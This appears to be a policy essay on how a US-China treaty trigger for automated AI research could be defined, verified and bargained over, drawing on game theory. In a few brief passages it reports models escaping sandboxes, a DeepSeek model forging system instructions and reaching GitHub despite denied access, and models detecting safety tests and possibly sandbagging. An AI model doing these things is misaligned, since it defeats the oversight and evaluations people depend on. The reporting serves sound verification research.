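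OpenAI has made similar requests at home. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the company wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government body that tests advanced models, to treat RSI as an urgent priority and develop standards for independent assessment. If Washington adopted such standards, its negotiators would have an indicator ready to offer, and China would have to decide whether to accept one that American companies had helped design.

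### The delay between two states

For a compute trigger, simple algebra gives the time between one state's crossing and the other's. Suppose the leading state's largest training run uses C₁ FLOP, the follower's uses C₂, and both figures grow by the same factor g every year. The leader reaches a threshold T after ln(T/C₁)/ln(g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The follower reaches it after ln(T/C₂)/ln(g) years. If R is the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, C₁/C₂, the difference between the two times is

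delay in years = ln(R)/ln(g)

As long as both states are still below the threshold and grow at the same rate, raising it postpones both crossings by the same amount and leaves the delay between them unchanged.

If the leader has ten times the follower's compute and both grow fivefold each year, the delay is 2.30/1.61 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. The tenfold lead and fivefold growth rate are illustrative, and the table shows how much the delay depends on them.

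| Leader's compute relative to follower's | Delay if compute triples yearly | Delay if it grows fivefold | Delay if it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.6 months | 5.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 5 times | 17.6 months | 12 months | 8.4 months |
| 10 times | 25.2 months | 17.2 months | 12 months |

Faster growth shortens the delay because the follower covers the same ratio in less time. If both states have passed the threshold before the treaty takes effect, the treaty binds both on the first day. If only the leader has passed it, the treaty binds the leader on the first day and the follower later, though after a shorter delay than the formula predicts.

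When the two states' training compute grows at different rates, the height of the threshold can determine which state it binds first. Suppose the leader starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and grows fivefold a year, while the follower starts at 10²⁵ and grows tenfold. The follower catches up after 3.3 years, when both are training with about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A threshold below that level binds the leader first, and a higher one binds the follower first. Export controls on chips can affect this calculation by slowing the follower's growth.

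Published estimates of the capability gap are much shorter than 17 months. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, lag the best closed models by four months. On cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months. These lags are only a rough measure of the gap between the United States and China. Chinese companies have released many of the best open models, but some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

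Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) allows a comparison by country, using ratings from Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic was rated 1,503, Alibaba 1,449 and DeepSeek 1,424. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the 54-point gap between Anthropic and Alibaba is a modest lead, meaning that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 58 per cent of the time. But voters' preferences are weak evidence of which model is better at AI research, and the ratings exclude unreleased models.

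By the same formula, a delay of four to seven months with fivefold yearly growth would mean that the leader had only 1.7 to 2.6 times as much compute as the follower. Either the true ratio is well below ten, or something other than compute is shortening the delay.

### How better algorithms change the order

Better algorithms are one plausible explanation. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of better algorithms by how much less compute a model needs to reach a fixed score. Halving the compute needed would count as a twofold gain in efficiency.

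Suppose that automating some large part of AI research takes a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP today, and that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. The requirement falls to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP after one year and to 10²⁶ after about 25 months. From then on, a state could automate that research without triggering a treaty whose only threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP. The parties could lower the threshold each year, but they would have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, and a laboratory with a secret improvement would have no reason to disclose it.

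Efficiency gains also shorten the delay between the two states reaching a capability trigger. If capability depends on compute multiplied by efficiency, and efficiency grows by a factor a each year in both countries, the delay becomes ln(R)/ln(g × a). With the same tenfold ratio and fivefold growth in compute, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency cuts the delay from 17 months to about 10. If the follower's methods are also twice as efficient as the leader's, the delay falls to about 7 months, at the top of the range found on cyber tasks. Other combinations of numbers would give the same result, so the agreement proves little, but it shows that a large gap in compute can coexist with a small gap in capability.

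METR's work at Anthropic gives a real example of progress that compute does not capture. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident the recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. The acceleration would therefore not have made a FLOP threshold trigger any sooner, even though faster progress is what worries people about research automation.

### Which trigger each state would prefer

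Given their interests, each side presumably prefers triggers that bind the other first, but the data complicate this inference.

The case that compute triggers favour China assumes that American laboratories have the larger training runs. Under separate activation, a threshold above both countries' current runs would bind the United States first, and China could continue unrestrained for perhaps a year or more. A capability trigger would probably also bind the United States first, but for a shorter time, if the four to seven months are any guide. China could gain further from a compute trigger if its developers learned efficient methods from published research or from studying American models, since they might automate research without reaching the threshold. The spread of these methods is also an assumption, and no measured ratio between the two countries' compute supports the 17 months.

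This case would reverse if Chinese compute overtook American compute before either country reached a high threshold. It would also reverse if American developers had more efficient methods, so that Chinese developers needed more compute for the same result, as in the earlier example of Astria and Borea. Anthropic's acceleration suggests that an American laboratory can speed up its research without making its training runs grow faster. If so, it could exploit the gap in a compute treaty as well as a Chinese laboratory could.

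The argument that compute triggers favour the United States starts from control of the hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a system modelled on the control of nuclear materials, in which an international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. The largest training runs could go to a joint project of the United States and its allies. Under this system, the United States would keep training the most powerful models, and a rival that stayed outside would struggle to get the chips it needed to compete.

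But this advantage comes mainly from the chip rules and the joint project, and only slightly from the threshold. Without them, a compute trigger would bind whichever state crossed the threshold first. China could also weaken the arrangement by making enough good chips itself. If it joined and were certified, it would presumably regain the right to import chips, which might raise its growth rate and turn the arrangement in its favour.

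A state will care about how soon a trigger would bind it and how long it would be bound alone, as well as which state is bound first. Suppose a compute trigger would bind the United States after 12 months and China after 29, while an automation trigger would bind the United States after 6 months and China after 11. Both would bind the United States first. An American government that wanted as much time as possible before any restriction would choose compute. One that feared being restrained while China caught up would choose automation, because it would be restricted alone for 5 months instead of 17. Bessent's warnings about losing the race suggest the second choice, though he has never discussed such a trigger.

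China's choice looks easier in this example, since the compute trigger leaves it unrestricted for 18 months longer. But if Beijing thought that American laboratories were close to losing control of their systems, it might accept an earlier restriction on itself to stop them after 6 months instead of 12. Joint activation would restrict both states at the same time, so neither would have to go first.

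OpenAI's behaviour also fits poorly with the simple version of the claim. It is probably among the first companies that a research automation trigger would affect, yet it has asked for shared measures and for limits on when development should continue. OpenAI may expect the rules to hold back its competitors as well, or prefer rules that it has helped to write. It has also risked little so far, since it named no threshold. The Chinese government cannot infer what the US government would sign from one American company's willingness to accept restraint.

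## What each state can observe of the other's automated AI research

A research automation trigger only works if somebody notices that a state has crossed the threshold. Without inspectors, each government must rely on what it can see from outside and what the other country's companies choose to publish. The table lists the main signs, with approximate delays.

| What an outsider can watch | What it mainly reveals | How late |
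|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power supply | Compute | Early, since construction comes before use |
| Chip purchases | Compute | Around delivery, but later or never for smuggled and rented chips |
| Published models | Released capability | One to five weeks after release, and perhaps months after internal use began |
| Technical papers | Training methods and some incidents | Usually at release or afterwards |
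| Company disclosures | Internal automation, if the company reports it | About a month for the latest American figures |
| Hiring | Size of the research staff | Months |
| Espionage | Potentially any of these | Unpredictable |

### Buildings, chips and staff

A government that wanted to cheat would avoid building a large data centre, because it is hard to hide during construction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret sites, because newer training methods let many small data centres work together, while the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. It also says that power consumption is unlikely to reveal what the chips are doing if a state wants to hide it. A site running thousands of research agents could look much like one answering customers' questions.

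A count of chips sold to China would also miss part of the computing capacity its laboratories use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, data centres elsewhere in Asia have been renting capacity to Chinese companies for some time. Washington can see some of this trade because the most sought-after chips come from an American company, Nvidia, and the US government recently tightened the rules on such rentals. It would see less if Chinese laboratories moved to Chinese chips, as DeepSeek is trying to do.

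Even from an accurate count of a rival's chips, a state can infer less about the rival's research than it used to. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic use their combined compute. Pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of building a model, took 67 per cent in early 2024 and is projected to take 7 per cent by late 2026. An observer who still assumed then that a big cluster was mostly for pre-training would be badly wrong.

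Staff numbers, one of the indicators that Chan and colleagues suggest, are easier to find because employees change jobs and companies advertise vacancies. But a small staff does not prove that a company has automated its research. Qian reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. Chinese laboratories have fewer chips to offer researchers and pay roughly an eighth of American salaries, which could explain much of the difference.

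### Testing the other side's models

The United States gets its best public view of Chinese AI from the models themselves, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one of them, GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released on 16 June 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, so Z.ai could not see the tests or substitute a different model. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

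The results fell short of some of the company's claims. Z.ai had said GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 percentage points on a well-known public coding test and by 19 on PortBench. Developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or not, so a rival's private test is a useful check on exaggerated claims.

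CAISI has also become faster at publishing results. It took 36 days for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 and 22 days for GLM-5.2. In July 2026, it and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 after seven days, before Moonshot had released the weights, but this assessment was less thorough. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the way Moonshot hosted the model allowed only selected tests, and the overall estimate of its cyber ability rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

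The same assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24 per cent on that benchmark, while CAISI's report two weeks earlier gave it 21. This difference hardly matters to an analyst who wants a rough idea of a rival's ability, but if a state's obligations began at 22 per cent, it could determine whether they applied. Faster assessments could make such problems worse. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has urged the Commerce Department to publish an assessment within 72 hours of each major release, according to a Chinese translation of its report published on the website Huxiu (2026).

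CAISI's tests also don't measure research automation. They covered mathematics, science, software and cyber skills, which show what a model might contribute to research but not whether Z.ai had used it for that purpose. The tests also start late. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Z.ai's researchers could have been using the model for much longer.

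China cannot examine the strongest American models as closely, because their developers keep the weights private. A Chinese evaluator can send questions to a public version, but the American company runs the model, can record the questions and can close the account. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes one published comparison, from September 2026, in which an Alibaba unit tested whether its own Qwen3.8 and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai would try to leave a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, in search of answers. Z.ai's model was the most inclined to try.

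That comparison came from a company, though. Chinese institutes have published tests of domestic models, sometimes with little detail. One of them, CAICT, rated the risks of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 but anonymised most of the results it reported, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Chinese agencies may well test American models in private.

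Public access to American models also lets Chinese developers learn by copying them. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that the FBI and two other American agencies accused these developers in September of extracting capabilities from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described fraudulent accounts and proxy networks set up to collect the models' answers. Several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from such extraction. If the accusation is right, the queries would also give American companies some evidence of which capabilities their rivals were trying to acquire.

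The United States may soon be able to observe less about Chinese models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that on 16 October China proposed export controls on advanced AI, with tests that include training compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, two trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten. The controls would not cover access through an online service. If the best Chinese models were available only that way, CAISI would be in the same position as it was with Kimi K3. The effect is uncertain because the draft reportedly exempts technology already in the public domain and offers automatic licences for some open-source exports (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

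Exporters already have to register transfers of the listed technologies, even though the rules are still a draft. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets this as a way for Beijing to collect data before it decides what to license. The Chinese government will therefore learn more about China's advanced models, while foreigners may learn less. The draft also contains the same compute threshold as California's law. Chinese officials evidently consider a FLOP threshold workable for export control, though a treaty would be very different from an export rule.

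### What laboratories publish about themselves

China can see more of American developers' internal automation than the United States can see of Chinese developers'. A Chinese official can read automation figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, METR's assessment of Anthropic, and the system cards in which American developers describe a new model's tests and risks. These disclosures leave out a lot. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment.

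Chinese companies publish far less about their testing. SemiAnalysis examined 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31, only nine of which were available by launch, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. SemiAnalysis stressed that a lack of published results does not prove that a company ran no tests. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers.

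Chinese laboratories' technical papers can be surprisingly frank. DeepSeek disclosed that a model had reached the code-sharing site GitHub after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training. An American analyst can learn from such papers that these companies train capable agents, but not what share of the research the agents do. Colville adds that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Z.ai's Tang Jie has said that recursive self-improvement is one of the company's goals, but Washington cannot tell from this how much progress the company has made.

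A state may learn a little from the accounts of its rival's companies. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so it has to publish financial results. If these separated spending on computing from spending on staff, they would give a rough estimate of the capital share that Chan and colleagues proposed as an indicator. Annual accounts would arrive too late to catch a fast change.

Unequal delays in detection can shift the burden of a trigger even if both states obey it and neither lies. In the earlier example, an automation trigger bound the United States after 6 months and China after 11. Suppose American figures appear one month late, while evidence that a Chinese laboratory has met the trigger takes four months to emerge because the laboratory uses its model internally before releasing it. The treaty would then bind the United States after 7 months and China after 15, so the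 United States would be restricted alone for 8 months instead of 5.

### Spies and insiders

Espionage could fill this gap, since an agent or an intercepted message might reveal an internal automation figure that a company would never publish. Outsiders can say little about how well it works. The House committees received classified briefings and added a classified annex to their report. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* quotes an American official who believed that a public warning by China's spy chief reflected private thinking in Xi's government. The article also reports American evidence that entities linked to China were trying to steal or replicate the most advanced American models.

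Employees are another possible source of information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, including claims about how a company develops its models. They would probably work less well in China, where many laboratories have no whistleblower policy.

### Whose evidence should count

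States that differ in how well they can observe each other will want different rules of evidence. In the Astria and Borea example, suppose Astria's intelligence would detect a crossing by Borea 90 per cent of the time, while Borea's would detect one by Astria only 30 per cent of the time. If each state judges the other by its own intelligence, Borea will probably have to stop when it crosses and Astria probably won't. If joint inspectors would instead catch either state 80 per cent of the time, Astria would give up a little certainty about Borea and become far more likely to face restrictions itself. Borea would gain on both counts. Astria therefore prefers to rely on national intelligence, and Borea prefers joint inspection.

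Astria has other reasons to favor this arrangement, since it can keep its sources secret and choose when to make an accusation. For Borea, the arrangement means that a rival can impose obligations on it with evidence Borea never gets to examine. The dispute over copied models is already somewhat like this, because American companies hold the account records on which the accusation depends.

Which country resembles Astria depends on the indicator. For a capability trigger, it is the United States, which can test Chinese weights on its own servers. Washington could accept its own results, while Beijing would have good reason to ask for joint tests that included unreleased American models. For a trigger based on the share of research that AI leads, the positions are closer to the reverse. China can read American figures, but the United States has almost no comparable figures from China, so Washington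 would need Chinese laboratories to make declarations or grant access. This may partly explain why senior American officials doubted that anyone could verify an agreement, as the Los Angeles Times reported.

Beijing could not count on seeing American companies' automation figures for long, because the companies publish them largely by choice and might stop once a high figure meant halting their research. Requiring companies to declare the figures would protect China against that, but the requirement would also apply to Chinese laboratories. Declarations without inspection might be an acceptable compromise for a secretive government, although both sides would be tempted to report numbers just below the threshold. Z.ai's coding claims, by contrast, were too high because the company was trying to attract customers.

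### Misjudging a rival

Both governments may also see less than they think. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that a Chinese model CAISI tested in April was about eight months behind the American frontier. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the best Chinese and American models at about 3 per cent. In November the House committees warned that even a six-month American lead no longer held in cybersecurity. These findings cover different skills and use different units, so they may all be defensible, but an official could cite them in support of almost any policy.

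Qian argues that Americans often mistake China's resources and ambitions for progress in AI. People cite the fact that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States as a reason it will win, but industry uses almost two thirds of that electricity, and spare power does not make up for a shortage of advanced chips. An intelligence agency with better data could still make the same mistake if it relied on whatever was easiest to measure.

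Tests can also mislead. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reported that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, had found that several Chinese models could recognise a safety test and change their behaviour. The Beijing group Fangcun gave a similar warning about its own tests of a DeepSeek model, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Both findings concern safety behaviour, but if a model also held back on tests of research ability, a foreign evaluator could place it below a threshold it had already passed.

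Intelligence agencies have misjudged a rival's research before. On 20 September 1949 the CIA estimated in a memorandum that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably have one by mid-1953. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb three weeks earlier, on 29 August. American aircraft had already collected radioactive debris from the test, and President Truman announced it on 23 September. Such physical evidence can correct a bad estimate within weeks. A similar error about automated AI research could last much longer, because a laboratory that hands its research over to AI may leave no comparable evidence until it releases a model.

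## Bargaining models in which each side knows things the other does not

In 1949 the United States could have asked Moscow how close it was to building a bomb, but would have had no reason to believe the answer. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of bargaining between parties in this position. Most of these models are about wars, treaties or sales, so they need some adaptation to apply to an AI trigger. They are still useful for identifying which obstacles to agreement better information would remove.

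### Why a state's word is not enough

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states ever fight, given that war destroys part of what they are fighting over. He imagined two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any peaceful split that leaves each with more than $30. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. But if each side is sure it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

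Talks on a trigger could fail in the same way, leading to an unrestrained race instead of war. If Washington and Beijing each expected to win the race, each would want a definition more favorable to itself than the other could accept.

Two rivals who are both certain of winning often don't compare their evidence, even though they can't both be right and would seem to gain from doing so. Fearon's explanation is that each has private information, meaning things it knows about its own position that the other does not, and an incentive to misrepresent it. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it so that the rival cannot prepare. He proved that under these conditions an announcement that requires no sacrifice will generally change nothing. If a rival softened its demands whenever it heard a particular statement, every state would make that statement, true or not, and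 the rival would learn to ignore it.

Fearon gives the July 1914 crisis as an example. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect because German leaders expected Russia to bluff. The German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

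Sometimes a state wants its rival to know the truth but cannot reveal it. Before war broke out in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan might have won concessions by correcting the Russian estimate. But the Russians would not have believed a claim without proof, and proving it would have revealed Japan's plan of attack. Similarly, a laboratory that proved how far it had automated its research might reveal its methods.

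### A strict offer and a loose one

Private information can cause states to miss an agreement. Suppose that Astria, an imaginary state, is drafting a treaty with its rival Borea and no longer knows how automated Borea's laboratories are. Astria can make only one offer, either a strict trigger with a low threshold or a loose trigger with a high one. The strict trigger is worth 10 to Astria, but Borea will accept it only if its laboratories are far from the threshold, because otherwise it would have to stop almost at once. The loose trigger is worth 6 to Astria, and Borea will accept it in either case. No deal is worth 0.

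Let p be the probability that Borea is near the threshold. The strict offer is worth 10 × (1 − p) to Astria on average, and the loose offer is worth 6. Astria should therefore make the strict offer when p is below 0.4.

| Chance that Borea is near | Average value of strict offer | Value of loose offer | Astria's better offer | Chance that talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 6 | Strict | 10% |
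| 30% | 7 | 6 | Strict | 30% |
| 39% | 6.1 | 6 | Strict | 39% |
| 50% | 5 | 6 | Loose | 0% |

Whenever the talks fail, Astria has lost a reasonable gamble, and both states would have accepted the loose trigger. The risk of failure is greatest just below the switching point, where Astria accepts a 39 per cent chance of no treaty in return for an average gain of 0.1. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes the general trade-off, in which a larger offer is more likely to succeed but leaves less for the state that makes it.

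The example also shows the value of intelligence. If Astria could see Borea's position, it would make the strict offer to a distant Borea and the loose one to a near Borea. When p is 0.3, Astria's average payoff would be 8.8, compared with 7 without the information, so it should be willing to give up as much as 1.8 to learn Borea's position.

Asking Borea whether it is near would not help. If a distant Borea gains 2 from the strict trigger and 5 from the loose one, it has a good reason to claim that it is near. Fearon's remedy is a costly signal, an action that a state would be unwilling to take if its claim were false. For example, Borea might support its claim by shutting some data centres for several months, which would reduce its payoff by 3.5. A distant Borea wouldn't do this to gain an extra 3. A near Borea that valued the loose trigger at 4 would do it, and the two states would always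 reach an agreement, but the shutdown would cancel out most of near Borea's gain.

Even a correct model of this kind cannot predict how a particular negotiation will end. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin landed heads. In the example, an analyst who knew that p was 0.3 could predict that 30 per cent of such negotiations would fail, but not whether this Borea would refuse.

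### Whether a better procedure would help

A mediator could prevent failure in the example by always proposing the loose trigger, but many bargaining problems have no such solution. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this by considering a buyer and a seller with one object, each of whom knows what the object is worth to himself but not to the other. They showed that, in general, a procedure needs outside money to make honest reporting best for both parties, ensure that neither expects to lose by taking part, and produce a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

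Giving both sides a reason to report their values honestly costs money. Suppose the seller values the object at 40 and the buyer at 60. The buyer has no reason to understate his value if the price he pays depends only on the seller's report, so the procedure charges him 40. For the same reason, it pays the seller the buyer's reported value of 60. Both now report honestly, but somebody has to supply the missing 20. When both values could lie anywhere in the same range, no other payment scheme that meets the three conditions closes this gap on average.

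Something similar could happen if Astria wanted to offer Borea other concessions in exchange for a strict threshold. Astria would understate how much it wanted the threshold, Borea would overstate the disadvantages of accepting it, and they would sometimes fail to agree on a threshold that suited both.

But the theorem fits states imperfectly. According to lecture notes from Ohio State University, its assumptions include that the object cannot be divided and that each party's value could fall anywhere within a continuous range. A numerical threshold can be divided, since a state that wants 50 per cent and one that wants 80 can settle on 65. Other parts of a trigger, such as the choice between separate and joint activation, are harder to split.

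Myerson and Satterthwaite also assume that the two sides' valuations are independent, which is doubtful for AI. If a Chinese laboratory discovered that automated research was likely to escape human control, a strict trigger would become more valuable to both governments.

The theorem applies only when it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both parties. If both governments already knew that a particular treaty text was better for each of them than no treaty, they could sign it. Optimists about AI agreements tend to assume that such a text exists. Bessent's warnings about losing the race suggest that the question is still open in Washington.

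Later research has found exceptions to this result. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that a payment is worth the same to a party whatever else it gets from the bargain. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop this assumption and show that efficient trade is possible if the parties' preferences do not depend too strongly on their private information. A later version of the paper lists other exceptions, including markets with several buyers and cases where expected gains are large and an uninformed third party covers any deficit. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, extend the problem to two assets at once, which is closer to a treaty with several clauses.

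An imperfect procedure can still preserve some of the gains from a deal. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) studies sales at a fixed price that neither party can change. If the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, private information eliminates at most half of the possible gains. By analogy, a standard threshold that outsiders proposed on a take-it-or-leave-it basis might work tolerably well, provided both governments were more likely than not to benefit.

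### Why a lasting treaty invites delay

In the example, Astria could make only one offer, but a real government whose strict offer had failed would be tempted to follow it with a loose one. A distant Borea that expected this would refuse the strict offer too. With the payoffs above, it would prefer to wait for the loose trigger unless waiting reduced that trigger's value by more than 60 per cent.

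*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models this sort of waiting. Two states prefer different treaties, but each would rather have either treaty than none. They hold out until one gives way, and then each can keep to the treaty or cheat. Earlier theorists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because a cheater has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon agreed that this makes a treaty easier to enforce, but showed that it also makes the treaty harder to agree on, because better terms are worth more if the treaty will last.

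In the version without private information, if neither state gives way at the start, the average wait is

wait = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x and y are the yearly values to the first state of its better and worse treaties, and the second state receives 1 − x or 1 − y. The yearly costs of having no treaty are c₁ and c₂, and r is the rate at which both states discount the future. Fearon gives an example in which x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and r is 10 per cent a year. The average wait is then one year, and the chance of agreement within a year is about 63 per cent. If r were 5 per cent, the average wait would double and the chance of agreement within a year would fall to 39 per cent. These are the slowest outcomes the model allows, and in others one state may concede immediately.

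Fearon then assumes that each state's cost lies between 1 and 2 and that only the state itself knows it. A state with cost c holds out for (1/r) × ln[c / (2(c − 1))] years. At a discount rate r of 10 per cent, a state with a cost of 1.5 gives up after about 4 years and one with a cost of 1.1 after about 17. A state proves that it can manage without a treaty by holding out, and this takes longer the more patient the two states are.

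States would therefore have reason to argue at length over a trigger that might govern AI for decades. Fearon also found that states settle sooner when the benefits of a deal will soon disappear. If both governments thought they had only a year or two before automated research became impossible to restrain, they would have less reason to wait for better wording. Giving the treaty an early expiry date would also lower the stakes, though the parties would soon have to negotiate again.

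Some historical evidence supports the theory. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued against giving up American bargaining power for little in return, because the Soviet economy could not match American military output forever. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the decisive concessions came just before the American negotiators' legal authority expired in 1967, though the parties let some deadlines pass in trade talks over the following decades. Fearon did not test the theory systematically, partly because it is hard to measure how much a government values the future. He also acknowledged that delay may disappear when the parties can choose among many compromises, as they could with a numerical threshold.

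His model also predicts that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a treaty's terms if they expect that they couldn't enforce any treaty. They will instead discuss how to improve monitoring, sign something vague for political reasons, or not negotiate at all. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced without defining them could be one such vague commitment, although most negotiations look vague at the beginning. A treaty is harder to enforce if cheating takes a long time to detect or if the terms are lopsided, which gives the disadvantaged state more reason to cheat.

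### Promises that lose their credibility

Better information cannot solve every bargaining problem. Powell points out that in the standard models of private information, a state that knew exactly what terms its rival would accept would always prefer to offer those terms. He thinks this does not fit the 1930s, when Britain became less willing to satisfy Hitler's aims as it became more certain of them.

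Powell's alternative is the commitment problem, in which both sides know the facts but one cannot make a believable promise about its future behaviour. Suppose a rising state has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war today, and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. A rival that fights now can expect 60 per cent of the remaining four fifths, or 48 per cent of the original total. If the rising state's chance of winning will soon be 70 per cent, it will then be able to insist on 56 per cent and leave the rival with 44. A rival that cares enough about the long run will do better to fight now. The rising state would promise to leave it 48 per cent, but nobody could enforce the promise later.

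If the rising state's chance went up only to 60 per cent, the rival would keep 52 per cent and choose peace. Given these losses from war, the rival would fight only if the shift exceeded 25 percentage points. Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts too fast for the gains from a peaceful deal to compensate.

Automated research might cause such a shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's work to a race for superintelligence. It argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk that one state will attack before the other succeeds. A government might instead leave the talks and race while it still had the lead.

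In Powell's model of bargaining over territory that affects military strength, sudden shifts in power can cause war where gradual ones do not. If each concession weakens a state only slightly, it can keep making concessions without a war. But giving up a mountain pass may change the military balance all at once, and with the same losses from war as before, a jump of more than 25 points leads patient states to fight. If self-improving AI produces a similar jump, promises of restraint afterwards cannot fix a trigger that lets one state pass that point first.

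Fearon observed in 1995 that a rising state may benefit from limiting its own new strength, because this removes its rival's reason to attack. A state close to automating its AI research might accept a trigger for the same reason. The trigger would have to stop the state before its strength jumped, so a threshold set safely below the dangerous level would help the rival more than a precise one set too late.

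Stopping research may not freeze the balance of power, though. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause during which both countries continue to install computing hardware. An agreement can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter secret research costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But the extra hardware makes secret research faster. In Gan's example, a follower would need 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later. The agreement stops being sustainable after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unsustainable from the start. These figures are not forecasts, because they depend on assumed national payoffs and an illustrative scenario. They do suggest that a trigger that restricted research but not hardware would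 become harder to enforce over time.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful. They assume governments understand the dangers of superintelligence, and conclude that each would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only if it expected the other to. On this view, the main task is to reassure each government through verification that the other is not racing. Even if they are right, the two governments would still have to agree on whom the trigger binds first, so Fearon's bargaining problem would remain.

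### What the models assume

Most of these models treat a state as a single decision-maker. Powell shows how much this simplification can matter by describing a case where both countries would gain from a settlement, but the faction governing one of them prefers war because victory would help it stay in power. Similarly, a trigger might serve a country's interests and still fail if the officials who agreed to it expected to be blamed for losing the race.

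The models also assume that each state knows its own position, but a government that does not require its laboratories to report how automated they are might know little more about them than its rival does. It could unknowingly make a false claim or accept a threshold that one of its laboratories had already crossed. Its payoffs may be just as unclear, since nobody knows how dangerous automated research will be or how much an early lead is worth.

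These models mostly leave out other countries. Fearon notes that when more parties are bargaining, a state that holds out risks being excluded. For example, France and Germany raised the prospect of their own free trade area when talks with Britain on the Single European Act stalled. Neither the United States nor China faces that threat here, because no trigger could work without both. Other governments could still help by paying for inspections. These payments would serve as the outside money in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

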